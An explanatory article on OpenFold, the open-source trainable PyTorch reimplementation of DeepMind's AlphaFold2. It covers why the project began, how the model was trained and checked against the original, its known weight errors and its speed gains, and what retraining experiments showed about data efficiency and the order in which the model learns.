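# OpenFold: Mohammed AlQuraishi and the open reimplementation of AlphaFold2

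## What was missing from the AlphaFold2 release, and why AlQuraishi's group rebuilt it

OpenFold is an open-source program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino-acid sequence. It reimplements AlphaFold2, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used to win the field's main contest in 2020 by an unprecedented margin. DeepMind released the model the following summer for anyone to download and use to predict structures, but did not release what others needed to retrain it from scratch on other data or for another task. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, set up the OpenFold project that year with Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz to supply the missing parts.

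### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that strongly affects what the protein does. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule and lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. A protein's sequence of amino acids is easy to read, but finding its shape usually means growing a crystal of the protein and working backwards from the way the crystal scatters X-rays, which can take months or even years, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures, holds about 200,000 of them, while billions of sequences are known.

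Simulations of moving atoms based on physics alone can fold only small proteins, of roughly 10 to 80 residues. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a chain of 100 residues would need about 10^52 years to find its shape by trying shapes at random. Researchers in structure prediction therefore try to predict only the final shape, not how the chain folds into it, and use any evidence that helps.

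The best evidence about a protein's shape turned out to come from evolution. Related proteins in different species have different sequences but much the same shape. A multiple-sequence alignment (MSA) arranges these sequences in a grid, with one sequence per row and corresponding positions in the same column. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges. A mutation that flips the charge at position 12 makes the two repel each other, and the protein works badly until a second mutation flips the charge at position 80. Across many species, columns 12 and 80 will then tend to change together, although they are 68 places apart along the chain. This pattern is called coevolution, and a program can use it as a hint about which parts of the chain end up side by side.

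In the early 2010s researchers used such correlations to list probable contacts, meaning pairs of residues within about 8 Å (ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre) of each other. A separate program then searched for a fold that satisfied the list. Later methods used neural networks to predict distances instead of contacts. Many also started from templates, which are known structures of related proteins, when the PDB contained any.

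### How AlphaFold2 gets to coordinates

AlphaFold2 takes a protein's sequence, its MSA and a few templates, and predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) calls the first stage of the network the evoformer. It is a stack of 48 blocks that update two tables, the MSA and a pair representation. The pair representation has a cell for every pair of residues, where the network builds up information about their relative positions. In each block, the network multiplies the MSA's columns for residues i and j together, sums over all the sequences and uses the result to update cell (i, j). This is how information about coevolution reaches the pair representation. The pair representation in turn biases which positions the network compares with each other in the MSA. The network also updates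 the pair representation in triangles, using the cells for i–k and j–k to adjust the cell for i–j. It does this because the distances between three residues are only possible if none exceeds the sum of the other two. The network does not enforce that rule, but the triangular updates make it easy to learn.

The structure module then turns these tables into a shape, using the pair representation and the MSA row for the target protein. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the bodies start at the same point, facing the same way. Over eight rounds, the module moves and turns them, with nearby residues influencing each other most. It ignores the bonds that hold the chain together so that each part can move without dragging the rest along. A small extra network sets the side-chain angles. The whole of AlphaFold2 then runs up to three more times, each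 time with its previous output as an additional input. Training mainly minimises the frame aligned point error (FAPE). Computing FAPE involves aligning the predicted and true structures on the position and orientation of a single residue, measuring how far each atom is from its true position, capping the large errors, and repeating this for every residue.

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold2's accuracy drops substantially when the multiple sequence alignment (MSA) has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that adding sequences beyond about 100 improves it little.

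### Scoring a prediction

Most of the OpenFold results use a score called lDDT-Cα. Each residue has one central carbon atom, the Cα. The score takes the distances between Cα atoms that are near each other in the true structure (within 15 Å, by the usual convention) and checks how well the prediction reproduces them, at four levels of strictness:

lDDT-Cα = (f₀.₅ + f₁ + f₂ + f₄) / 4

Here f₀.₅ is the fraction of distances that are right to within 0.5 Å, f₁ the fraction right to within 1 Å, and so on. If 60 of 100 nearby distances are right to within 0.5 Å, 80 to within 1 Å, 95 to within 2 Å and all 100 to within 4 Å, the score is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 1.00) / 4, or 0.84. A perfect prediction scores 1. Because only local distances count, a prediction that gets each half of a protein right but the angle between them wrong still scores well.

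AlphaFold2 also estimates the lDDT-Cα of each residue in its predicted structure, and this estimate, called pLDDT, serves as its confidence score. Jumper and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and true accuracy over 10,795 chains more recent than the training data.

GDT-TS measures the overall fit between the predicted structure and the real one when they are superimposed. It runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of residues in the right place. According to Bouatta and colleagues, a score of about 70 means that the overall fold is correct, 90 means that the atomic details are correct too, and anything above 95 is within experimental accuracy.

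GDT-TS is the main score at CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold2 reached a median of 92.4. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, admitted that he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s.

### What DeepMind published and what it kept

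In that post, AlQuraishi also complained that DeepMind's talk at the contest had been "almost entirely devoid of detail", and warned that the company would lose goodwill if it withheld the method. The paper that followed on 15 July 2021 addressed most of this complaint. Its long supplement set out the architecture and training procedure, with pseudocode. DeepMind also released the code for running the model (inference code) and the weights, the numbers that the model had learned in training. The raw data behind the training set was public as well, including a database of 2.2 billion protein sequences that DeepMind had used to build its MSAs. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the manuscript, wrote that month in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), "All in all I am very happy with how DeepMind handled this". OpenFold therefore seems unlikely to have been a protest against secrecy at DeepMind.

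The release still lacked the training code, which carries out the procedure described in the supplement, and the MSAs that DeepMind had computed for its training proteins. In principle, anyone could recompute the MSAs from public databases, but this requires a separate search for each of the hundreds of thousands of training proteins. The OpenFold team's substitute, a dataset called OpenProteinSet, took four million hours of donated computing. Understanding AI reports that many groups settled for adjusting DeepMind's finished weights rather than retraining the model from scratch.

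The lack of a way to train AlphaFold2 hardly mattered to a biologist who wanted to predict the shape of one ordinary protein, but Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, point to other uses that it blocked. Until OpenFold was released, researchers outside DeepMind could not vary the data or the design to see how the model's behaviour changed, or find out how well it predicts kinds of fold absent from its training data. Nor could they build a variant for a new task, such as predicting how a protein binds a small molecule. DeepMind had already shown that retraining could be useful. It trained AlphaFold2 again on proteins bound to each other to produce AlphaFold2-Multimer, which became the best available model for such complexes.

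An exchange in the comments under AlQuraishi's July 2021 post shows another problem with the missing training code. A written description was not quite enough, since even a reviewer of the paper could be wrong about how the model was trained. DeepMind trains the model on fragments of proteins, and AlQuraishi had explained at some length how it joins fragments from distant parts of a chain. A reader could not find this in the paper. AlQuraishi checked and corrected himself. The scheme had been in the draft he reviewed, but the contest version of AlphaFold2 did not use it and the final paper left it out. The reader then wondered whether the released models contained other undocumented changes, and added that one would normally check the code, but DeepMind had not released the training code.

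DeepMind also restricted commercial use. It released its code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use, so drug companies could read the method but not use the trained model. According to Google DeepMind's notes for version 2.1.2, the weights were later switched to CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with attribution, but were otherwise unchanged. A copy of the code at the Institut Pasteur in Paris received that version on 28 January 2022.

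### Why AlQuraishi took it on

AlQuraishi had been arguing about openness and academic science for some years by then, and he was also a competitor in the field. He had trained in computer engineering before taking a doctorate in biology, and in 2018, while a research fellow at Harvard, he entered CASP13 with a structure-prediction network he had built. It did not do well, and DeepMind's first AlphaFold, new to the contest, won. On his return he wrote a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), which became widely read, mostly for its second half. There he described "a broad sense of existential angst" among the academics at the meeting, himself included, and asked whether the best research would from now on happen in industrial laboratories, with "mere breadcrumbs" left for universities.

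AlQuraishi called the result "a serious indictment of academic science". Dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them, had worked on the problem for decades, and a team of about ten had beaten them all. He partly blamed secrecy. Groups guarded their ideas until each contest was over, so researchers learned from one another only once every two years. He also blamed a lack of resources. DeepMind had the people and computers to try out ideas quickly and discard most of them. University laboratories, he wrote, had almost no professionally paid research engineers, although scaling up a model like AlphaFold is largely a software problem. As early as 2013, according to Understanding AI, he had predicted that academic machine learning would struggle to stay relevant "without access to significant computing power".

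By 2021 AlQuraishi placed more emphasis on engineering. After reading the AlphaFold2 paper, he concluded that careful software had spared DeepMind from having to rely on brute-force computing power. He suspected that universities would find this the hardest part to copy, since a government can pay for more computers but in-house professional programmers are "a much taller order".

In his 2018 post, AlQuraishi asked researchers to share standard datasets, as he had done with ProteinNet, along with source code that would let others reproduce the training of a model. DeepMind's 2021 release fell just short of this, and OpenFold closely fits the request. But other advice in his posts points the opposite way. In 2018 he told academics to look for problems that need new concepts and less engineering, and in 2020 he wrote that working on the same problems as DeepMind seemed redundant to him. OpenFold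 required heavy engineering on a problem DeepMind had already solved. The project is compatible with his advice if it is seen as building a tool for others rather than competing with DeepMind, and its stated aims support that reading, but it was still a change of course.

AlQuraishi does not claim that a belief in open source drove him from the start. Asked years later why he had stayed in a university instead of founding a company, he told Understanding AI that he wanted to pursue basic questions that might not pay for decades. He also mentioned watching large language models become increasingly restricted. He said open source was "not something that I thought I cared about all that much", but that he had "become a bit more of a true open source advocate".

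### Four aims and three dates

The team mainly aimed to reconstruct and publish what DeepMind had left out, the training code and the MSAs. It also wanted to rewrite the model so that it ran faster and other programmers could take it apart and reuse the pieces. DeepMind had written AlphaFold2 in JAX, Google's machine-learning framework, while the OpenFold team chose PyTorch, which far more researchers use. The team planned to use its trainable copy to study the model, especially how it learns. It also wanted drug companies to have a model they could legally use. DeepMind's licence change in January 2022 allowed this before OpenFold was out, but the companies stayed interested and some became funders.

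The team announced OpenFold's release on 22 June 2022, along with MSAs for the first 400,000 proteins. In its documentation, the team describes OpenFold as "a faithful but trainable PyTorch reproduction" of AlphaFold2. It released its own weights and training data under a permissive licence. A preprint followed in November 2022, and *Nature Methods* published the peer-reviewed paper on 14 May 2024.

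## How the model was rebuilt, trained and checked against AlphaFold2

The OpenFold team could copy the network from DeepMind's inference code and, according to OpenFold's documentation, followed that code wherever it differed from the published paper. For training, the team had only the written description, so it wrote its own code, rebuilt the data and trained a model from scratch to see whether the result was as good as DeepMind's.

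### The training data

To build AlphaFold2, Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on experimental structures from the PDB, then used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences from Uniclust30, a public database that groups related protein sequences. They trained the final model from scratch, drawing 25% of its examples from the PDB and 75% from these predictions. This procedure, called self-distillation, lets a model train on proteins whose structures nobody has determined, and it improved accuracy considerably.

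*OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team made its own version of this data. For each of about 140,000 unique chains in the PDB, the team computed three MSAs by searching different sequence databases. The search programs are sensitive but slow, and a single MSA can take several hours. The Flatiron Institute, a research institute in New York, supplied the computers. OpenFold's training set included about 132,000 unique experimental structures.

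For self-distillation, the team searched all of Uniclust30 against itself, which gave about 16 million MSAs, one for each group of related sequences. Many overlapped, so the team repeatedly removed the MSA whose main sequence appeared in the most other MSAs, until every remaining main sequence appeared only in its own. It then dropped MSAs whose main sequence was shorter than 200 residues or longer than 1,024, and those with fewer than 200 sequences. That left 270,262 MSAs, about a quarter fewer than DeepMind's 355,993, although both groups started from the same database. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the first filtering step, which the AlphaFold2 paper describes somewhat ambiguously.

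DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on PDB structures released up to April 2018. The OpenFold team used structures released up to December 2021, which added more than three years of experimental results. OpenFold's sequence databases were also newer.

The team generated the self-distillation predictions by running DeepMind's published AlphaFold2 weights inside OpenFold. Training its own model for this step would have meant training the full model twice, which would have cost too much. The team ignored predicted residues with a pLDDT below 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

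### The training run

OpenFold was trained in three phases, following a shortened schedule from the AlphaFold2 supplement. The first used 10 million samples, each a protein fragment of up to 256 residues with up to 128 sequences in its main MSA. The second used 1.5 million samples and raised those limits to 384 residues and 512 sequences. It also added penalties for physically impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms, and for wrong predictions of which atoms the experimenters had located. The last used 0.5 million samples and trained the model to estimate its own TM-score, a measure of overall fit to the experimental structure.

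The second phase takes more computing per sample than the first, but it barely changed the overall accuracy scores, even for proteins of more than 500 residues. It mainly removed chemically impossible geometry, and did so soon after it began. A group with little computing time could therefore shorten this phase with little loss.

The team trained on 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each processing one protein at a time. DeepMind had updated its model's weights after every 128 proteins. To approximate that, the OpenFold team combined the results of three rounds before each update, for an effective batch of 132 proteins. At that size, the first phase takes about 76,000 training steps. The whole run took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 47 days if all 44 GPUs ran without a break. The model reached most of its accuracy in the first few per cent of that time. DeepMind had needed about 11 days to train one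 model on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

The team released ten sets of weights, seven from snapshots of the main run and three from a branch trained without templates. The ten differ slightly, so a user can run several on the same protein to get alternative structures to compare.

### Checks against the original

One check was to swap the two programs' weights. DeepMind's weights run in OpenFold, and a conversion script lets OpenFold's weights run in DeepMind's program. The model's roughly 93 million weights would be of little use in a network that did its calculations differently. Automated tests also run parts of both programs on the same input. For most parts, the team aims for no output value to differ by more than 0.0001.

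Swapping weights tests only the code that makes predictions, so the team had to judge its training code by the model it produced. It compared that model with AlphaFold2 on nearly 200 proteins from CAMEO, a service that continuously tests prediction programs on newly solved structures. Ahdritz and colleagues report a mean lDDT-Cα of 0.911 for OpenFold and 0.913 for AlphaFold2. The team describes the proteins as unseen, but they came from the three months up to 16 January 2022. Taken literally, that period began before the December 2021 cut-off for training structures.

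The team's other comparison avoids this doubt, because it used targets from CASP15, the 2022 contest. OpenFold was still in training for much of the contest, so the team scored it afterwards and did not enter it blind. On 90 domains (parts of proteins that fold as a unit), the results were:

| Model | Mean GDT-TS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold | 73.8 | 68.6–78.8 |
| AlphaFold2 | 74.6 | 69.7–79.2 |

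The intervals are about ten points wide, largely because some domains are much harder than others, so on their own they don't rule out a difference of a few points. Comparing results domain by domain is more informative, and OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of the domains.

These scores show that OpenFold is about as accurate as AlphaFold2, but the two models are not fully independent. For roughly three-quarters of OpenFold's training samples, the structure treated as correct was an AlphaFold2 prediction. If AlphaFold2 makes some mistake confidently and often, OpenFold may have learned to make it too. Both models would then score lower on the same proteins, and their averages would be closer than those of two models trained separately.

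Fifteen shorter runs, which used only the PDB part of the team's data, provide some evidence that the training code works without AlphaFold2's predictions. After 10,000 training steps, these models averaged 0.866 on 180 CAMEO proteins, ranging from 0.848 to 0.881. Ahdritz and colleagues report in the OpenProteinSet paper that the fully trained model scored 0.907 on the same set. The full run was also more than seven times as long, so the difference of 0.04 can't be attributed to AlphaFold2's predictions alone. To isolate their contribution, the team would have had to train a first model of its own and use that model's predictions instead.

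### The loss function and the stalled runs

The short runs also brought out a problem with FAPE, the main structural loss. Write Tᵢ for the predicted position and orientation of residue i, xⱼ for the predicted position of atom j, and add a star for the true values. Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ is then the position of atom j measured from residue i. Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, gives the error for each such pair as

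dᵢⱼ = ‖ Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − (Tᵢ*)⁻¹xⱼ* ‖

The clamped loss, averaged over N residues and M atoms, is

FAPE = (1 / NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ min(dᵢⱼ, 10 Å) / 10 Å

Rotating or shifting the whole predicted structure does not change FAPE, because every position is measured relative to a residue. OpenFold's code also uses 10 Å as the default for both the clamp and the divisor, according to seoklab's reference page for that code, *openfold.utils.loss*.

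The clamp stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating training, but it also hides some improvements. Suppose that, measured from one residue, three atoms are off by 2, 6 and 30 Å. They contribute 0.2, 0.6 and 1 to the loss, an average of 0.6. If the model moves the third atom to within 20 Å of its true position, the prediction is better but the average is still 0.6, so the model gets no signal from the improvement. Without the clamp, the average would fall from 1.27 to 0.93.

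For each batch, DeepMind's procedure therefore has a 10% chance of leaving the backbone part of FAPE unclamped for every protein. Clamping the other batches does little harm late in training, because most atoms are already within 10 Å. Early on, most are far outside it, and the clamped batches carry little useful information. Long runs of clamped batches are also likely. The chance that any given 20 batches in a row are all clamped is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

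The OpenFold team fixed this by deciding separately for each protein whether to apply the clamp. One in ten proteins is still unclamped, but these are now spread across all batches. A batch of 128 has about 13 unclamped proteins on average. The chance that it has none is 0.9¹²⁸, or about 1.4 in a million, so this will probably not happen even once in 76,000 steps.

The team compared the two rules by training repeatedly from different random starting points. Of five runs under DeepMind's rule, two converged quickly, two converged late and one never did. All 15 runs under the new rule converged quickly. If the rule made no difference, the chance that all three late or failed runs would be among the five using DeepMind's rule would be under 1%. Ahdritz and colleagues also found that training reached high accuracy about 30% faster with the new rule. A model trained to completion after the change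 scored 0.902 on the CAMEO set, almost the same as before, so the change does not appear to reduce final accuracy.

Five runs are too few to say how often the old rule fails. Ahdritz and colleagues write that the large majority of runs with the original version went normally. Problems could also have causes other than the clamp. According to *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025), FAPE needs clamping to train stably and can still be very unstable early in training.

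The stalled runs levelled off at an lDDT-Cα between 0.30 and 0.35 across different computers, OpenFold versions, modified networks and users. If such a run continued well past 10,000 steps, its accuracy would suddenly jump above 0.8 and then improve much as in a normal run.

Ahdritz and colleagues could not determine whether the plateau comes from an error in OpenFold's code or from AlphaFold2's own design. The new rule works, but it could be compensating for either. DeepMind might be able to find the cause by running its original training code many times. The question also matters for the published weights, because the team's main run used the old rule. That run converged at the expected speed, but the team says it is unclear whether a hidden fault could have affected it in some other way.

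### Known errors in the released weights

The team found some definite mistakes during and after the main run, when it was no longer practical to start again. The more serious one was a bug in the data-loading code that removed every template from the self-distillation proteins throughout the first phase. Only the PDB proteins, about a quarter of the samples, had templates. The team fixed the bug for the later phases and ran them slightly longer to compensate.

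The damage does not show up in the overall accuracy scores, probably because templates matter little when a protein has a good MSA. But OpenFold's weights do worse than AlphaFold2's on tasks that depend on templates, and there is evidence that the model ignores a template's amino-acid sequence. In shorter training runs after the fix, OpenFold used templates as well as AlphaFold2 does, so the problem is in the released weights, and retraining with the current code should avoid it.

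The other mistake concerned gradient clipping, which limits how far a single training step can change the weights. AlphaFold2's procedure applies the limit to each protein's contribution before combining the contributions in a batch. OpenFold applied it only after combining them, so one unusual protein could have an outsized effect on a step. The developers of Uni-Fold, another open platform for protein-folding models, noticed the difference first. Their experiments suggest that limiting each protein separately gives slightly better accuracy. The loss of accuracy in OpenFold's weights is therefore small, and the CAMEO and CASP15 scores already reflect it.

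Because the weights are interchangeable, a user can avoid both errors by loading AlphaFold2's weights into OpenFold, while keeping OpenFold's gains in speed and memory. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend this when templates are likely to be important, which is most likely for a protein with few known relatives. OpenFold's documentation also directs users to DeepMind's weights for protein complexes, which OpenFold predicts by running AlphaFold-Multimer. For an ordinary single protein with a deep MSA, the choice of weights should make little difference.

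### Memory and speed

AlphaFold2 is a small model by current standards, but its intermediate results need a great deal of memory. Much of this comes from attention, which compares positions with one another. In the parts of the network that work on the pair representation, the memory needed grows with the cube of the protein's length unless the software is designed to prevent this, so doubling the length takes eight times as much. In the second phase of training, a single table of intermediate numbers could fill 12 GB of a processor's 40 GB of memory.

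Moving to PyTorch made the memory problems worse at first. JAX compiles a whole model before running it, which saves time and memory, while the PyTorch version the team used ran operations one at a time. Free memory also broke up into pieces too small to use, so an early version of OpenFold often crashed with as little as 40% of the memory in use.

The team rewrote the most demanding attention step to overwrite its own table instead of making new copies, which cut the step's peak memory to a fifth of what standard PyTorch code needed. For prediction, they added a slightly slower method that computes attention in small blocks and never holds the full table in memory. They also reorganised one of the triangular updates to need two and a half copies of the pair representation instead of the five a simple version needs. OpenFold adjusts its block size to the memory available, and for very long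 proteins it can move data to the computer's main memory, which is much slower. FlashAttention, a published method that reduces traffic between different parts of a GPU's memory, speeds up predictions by up to 15% for proteins of 1,000 residues or fewer.

Other changes help people train the model. OpenFold can train in an older 16-bit number format that AlphaFold2 does not support by default, which lets laboratories use older GPUs such as Nvidia's V100. The team also simplified the choice of templates. DeepMind's procedure opens the structure file of every candidate template before choosing at most four, while OpenFold opens files only for the candidates it draws. This makes the step at least five times faster and, by the team's estimate, changes template quality only marginally.

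In the team's tests on a single GPU, AlphaFold2 crashed on proteins longer than about 2,500 residues, while OpenFold handled more than 4,000. DeepMind's software can also move data to main memory, which lets it exceed this limit. OpenFold's documentation describes a 4,600-residue complex that OpenFold could predict on one A100 and that took AlphaFold-Multimer more than twice as long.

Published figures for OpenFold's speed differ. In the introduction to their *Nature Methods* paper, Ahdritz and colleagues report that OpenFold is three to five times faster than AlphaFold2 for most proteins. The figure is up to four times in the results and three to four times in the caption to their measurements. The documentation describes OpenFold as faster "sometimes by as much as 2x", with the greatest gains on newer GPUs. It separately lists an attention routine, developed with the DeepSpeed4Science initiative,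 that makes predictions up to four times faster and cuts peak memory 13-fold.

The safest figure to quote for OpenFold's speedup over AlphaFold2 is three to four times, which is what the team measured. They used one 40 GB A100, deep MSAs and the maximum number of templates, and ran AlphaFold2 under JAX 0.3.13. Other hardware or a newer JAX could change the ratio. The speedup applies only to the neural network. A new protein still requires a search of the sequence databases for its relatives, which can take hours with the sensitive programs that DeepMind used, while AlphaFold2's network takes about a minute on a protein of 384 residues. OpenFold offers a faster search program, MMseqs2, as an alternative. Users who already have the MSAs, or who want to run the network many times on the same proteins, gain the most.

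## What retraining showed about small datasets, unseen folds and the order of learning

A full training run of OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU-hours, too many to repeat for every question about the model. But Ahdritz and colleagues found that OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours and about 95% after 2,500. On the GPUs used for the main run, 1,500 GPU-hours takes about 34 hours, compared with 47 days for the full run. The team could therefore train about thirty partial models, each on different data, in the computing time of one full model.

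The remaining 97% of the training time adds the last tenth of the accuracy, the rarer kinds of secondary structure and a better ability to rank structures by quality. The team tested this ranking by checking whether the model's confidence was higher for better decoys, which are alternative structures of varying quality for the same protein. Across 28 proteins, this ability developed much more slowly than accuracy did. The short runs are therefore a good guide to average accuracy but a poor one to these finer abilities.

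### Training on fewer proteins

The team wanted to know how much data the design needs, because other kinds of molecule have far fewer known structures than proteins (the PDB contains only 1,664 of RNA). It trained a new model on each of six random subsets, of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains, for at least 7,000 steps. It left out the self-distillation set because those structures came from a model trained on the whole PDB.

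A model trained on 10,000 chains, 7.6% of the total, passed an lDDT-Cα of 0.81 within 7,000 steps, while one trained on all the chains peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. Accuracy fell gradually with smaller subsets, and 1,000 chains still gave 0.64. Templates added little, even when data were scarce. Three runs with 10,000 chains converged at quite different speeds, so small differences between neighbouring subset sizes may be due to chance.

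A thousand chains provide more than a thousand training examples, because the model often sees a different fragment when a chain is repeated. At the main run's batch size of 132, 7,000 steps use 924,000 samples, so each chain would come up about 900 times. But the team did not train the small-data models to completion, so a large dataset might still matter more later in training, when the model is learning the rarer details.

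Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new architecture is 100 times more data-efficient than its predecessor, because a model trained on their smallest subset, less than 1% of the data, scored higher than the first AlphaFold. The comparison is loose. The new model's lDDT-Cα of 0.64 was measured on CAMEO proteins and the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 on CASP13, and a difference of 0.02 between two sets of proteins can't establish which model is better. According to *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), 31 of the 104 CASP13 domains had no related structure to build on and another 12 were borderline.

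The factor of 100 is doubtful too. It compares the 1,000-chain subset with OpenFold's full training set, and Ahdritz and colleagues put the first AlphaFold's training set at over 100,000 chains. Senior and colleagues report 29,427 domains, chosen to exclude close relatives. That makes the ratio nearer 30, and counting the subset in domains would lower it further, because many chains contain more than one. AlphaFold2's design clearly learns more from each structure than the first AlphaFold's did, but the evidence better supports "tens of times" than "100 times".

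The model also had much more information than the 1,000 structures. Each training and test protein came with an MSA, and coevolution can reveal contacts without any training on known structures. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold2 learns to predict a structure from an MSA, which is easier than predicting it from a single sequence. They add that nobody has shown the design to work on problems without a coevolutionary signal. RNA has such a signal, so it remains a plausible candidate for the design.

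Later experiments support this caveat. In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) ran OpenFold with AlphaFold2's weights on 154 CAMEO proteins and switched off one component at a time in all 48 blocks. Of the attention steps, the one within MSA columns mattered most. With all the others off, the median loss in TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.089. Skipping the ordinary processing layers between attention steps lowered the score by 0.77 to 0.83, which ruined the predictions. The method is crude, since a trained network may fail without a component only because it was trained with it.

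Proteins with few relatives provide a more direct test. Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues (2026) studied 8,974 groups of proteins from root-knot nematodes that have no detectable relatives outside that genus, in *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins*. AlphaFold2's average confidence for these proteins was below 0.7. Nobody has determined their structures, so AlphaFold2's accuracy on them is unknown, but low confidence coincided with disagreement between prediction programs. The programs still agreed on about 70% of the secondary structure.

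Models that work without MSAs may also need more structures. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports that such a model from Apple benefited when its training set grew from 160,000 structures to 8.6 million, most of them predicted. OpenFold's subsets all had fewer than 160,000 structures, so the results don't contradict each other. But the remark by Ahdritz and colleagues that AlphaFold2 is "hardly constrained" by the size or diversity of the PDB doesn't necessarily hold for protein models in general.

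### Leaving out whole kinds of fold

A random subset contains much the same mixture of shapes as the full dataset, so to test OpenFold on unfamiliar shapes, the team used CATH, a classification that sorts protein domains at four levels. Class, the broadest, describes the mix of α-helices and β-sheets. Architecture describes how these elements are arranged in space, and topology also takes account of how the chain connects them. Homologous superfamily, the narrowest level, groups domains that share a common ancestor. The classified domains covered four classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies.

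In one set of runs, the team set aside 100 random topologies and removed every chain containing them from the training data. It trained models on all the remaining topologies and on shrinking fractions of them, and tested the models on one protein from each topology it had set aside. It did the same with architectures, setting aside five and testing on 20 chains from each. For classes, it trained one model only on "mainly α" proteins and another only on "mainly β" proteins, and tested both on domains from neither class. All these models trained for about 7,000 steps without templates, because templates could have revealed the missing shapes.

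Even the narrowest training sets gave usable models. A model trained on 5% of the topologies, about 2,000 chains, scored close to 0.6 on unseen topologies. The model trained on the smallest architecture set, which contained one architecture, also peaked near 0.6 on unseen architectures. The two class models scored above 0.7 on domains that mix helices and sheets.

Each experiment had its own test proteins, so these scores are not comparable with one another. The team therefore also ran the final models on the usual CAMEO set:

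| Level | Training data | Mean lDDT-Cα on CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | 100% of those not set aside | 0.806 |
| Topology | 50% | 0.786 |
| Topology | 10% | 0.678 |
| Topology | 5% | 0.567 |
| Architecture | 100% of those not set aside | 0.795 |
| Architecture | 50% | 0.763 |
| Architecture | 10% | 0.627 |
| Architecture | 5% | 0.586 |
| Class | Mainly α only | 0.689 |
| Class | Mainly β only | 0.713 |

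The CAMEO proteins include folds that were in the training set and folds that were missing from it, so the table shows how much a narrow training set reduces accuracy overall. Halving the number of topologies lowers the score by only 0.02, but cutting the number to a tenth lowers it by 0.13. Variety also matters more than quantity, since training on the 2,000 chains from 5% of topologies gave 0.567, while training on 1,000 chains drawn at random gave 0.64.

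The team looked closely at two proteins. Lsi1, a channel that carries silicon into rice plants, is almost all helix, and part of the human protein TMED1 is mostly sheet. The α-trained model predicted Lsi1's helices accurately. On TMED1 it failed to form proper sheets and put a small helix where none belongs. The β-trained model predicted TMED1 reasonably well but gave Lsi1 badly aligned helices and a sheet that does not exist. Neither model failed completely. Where the α-trained model should have formed sheets, the chain followed roughly the right path, but its atoms were not placed precisely enough for DSSP, the standard program for labelling secondary structure, to recognise a sheet. (Ahdritz and colleagues attribute this last result to Lsi1, but presumably mean TMED1, since Lsi1 has hardly any sheet.)

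The class results are the most surprising and need the most caution. The team scored how well each model recovered secondary structure on the CAMEO set using F1, which combines the share of true elements found with the share of predicted elements that are right. The model trained on "mainly β" proteins scored 0.824 on helices, slightly above the 0.800 of the model trained on "mainly α" proteins. On sheets, the α-trained model scored 0.766 and the β-trained model 0.856. However, each model had seen a few examples of the other element, because "mainly α" proteins contain some sheets and "mainly β" proteins some helices. These few examples seem to have taught the models a lot. The class training sets were also large, at 15,400 chains for α and 21,100 for β.

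The score also makes all these models look better than they are. Because lDDT-Cα measures local structure, a prediction can reach 0.6 with the wrong overall fold. The team also measured GDT-TS on fragments of different lengths and found that narrow training sets disproportionately harmed predictions of global structure.

Ahdritz and colleagues infer that OpenFold learns mainly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, rather than from whole folds. This fits the results well, because excluding a topology from training removes one arrangement of helices and strands but leaves the same helices and strands in thousands of other proteins.

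### The order in which the model learns

The team also saved predictions throughout training and compared them with the true structures. To see whether small pieces come right before large ones, it cut the test proteins into fragments of 10, 20 and 50 residues and scored each length separately:

| Training step | GDT-TS, 10-residue fragments | GDT-TS, whole proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 50 | below 10 |
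| 3,000 | about 90 | about 70 |

In the first 300 to 400 steps, the fragments improved markedly while whole proteins barely changed. Progress paused at around step 1,000. From about step 1,800 all lengths improved quickly, the longer ones most, and by the end of training the gap between 10-residue fragments and whole proteins was only ten points. Some gap would exist at any stage, because 10 residues are easier to predict correctly than 300. The early improvement in fragments, while whole proteins barely changed, is better evidence that the model learned local structure first.

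Although the model learns local structure before global structure, it seems at first to learn helices and sheets, which are local structures, only after the overall shape. The score for sheets levelled off hundreds of steps after the overall shape did, and in animations of the training, proper helices and sheets appear only once the global shape is nearly final. The team used DSSP to label every residue and found that the model learned α-helices first, then β-sheets, then the less common elements, roughly in order of how often they occur.

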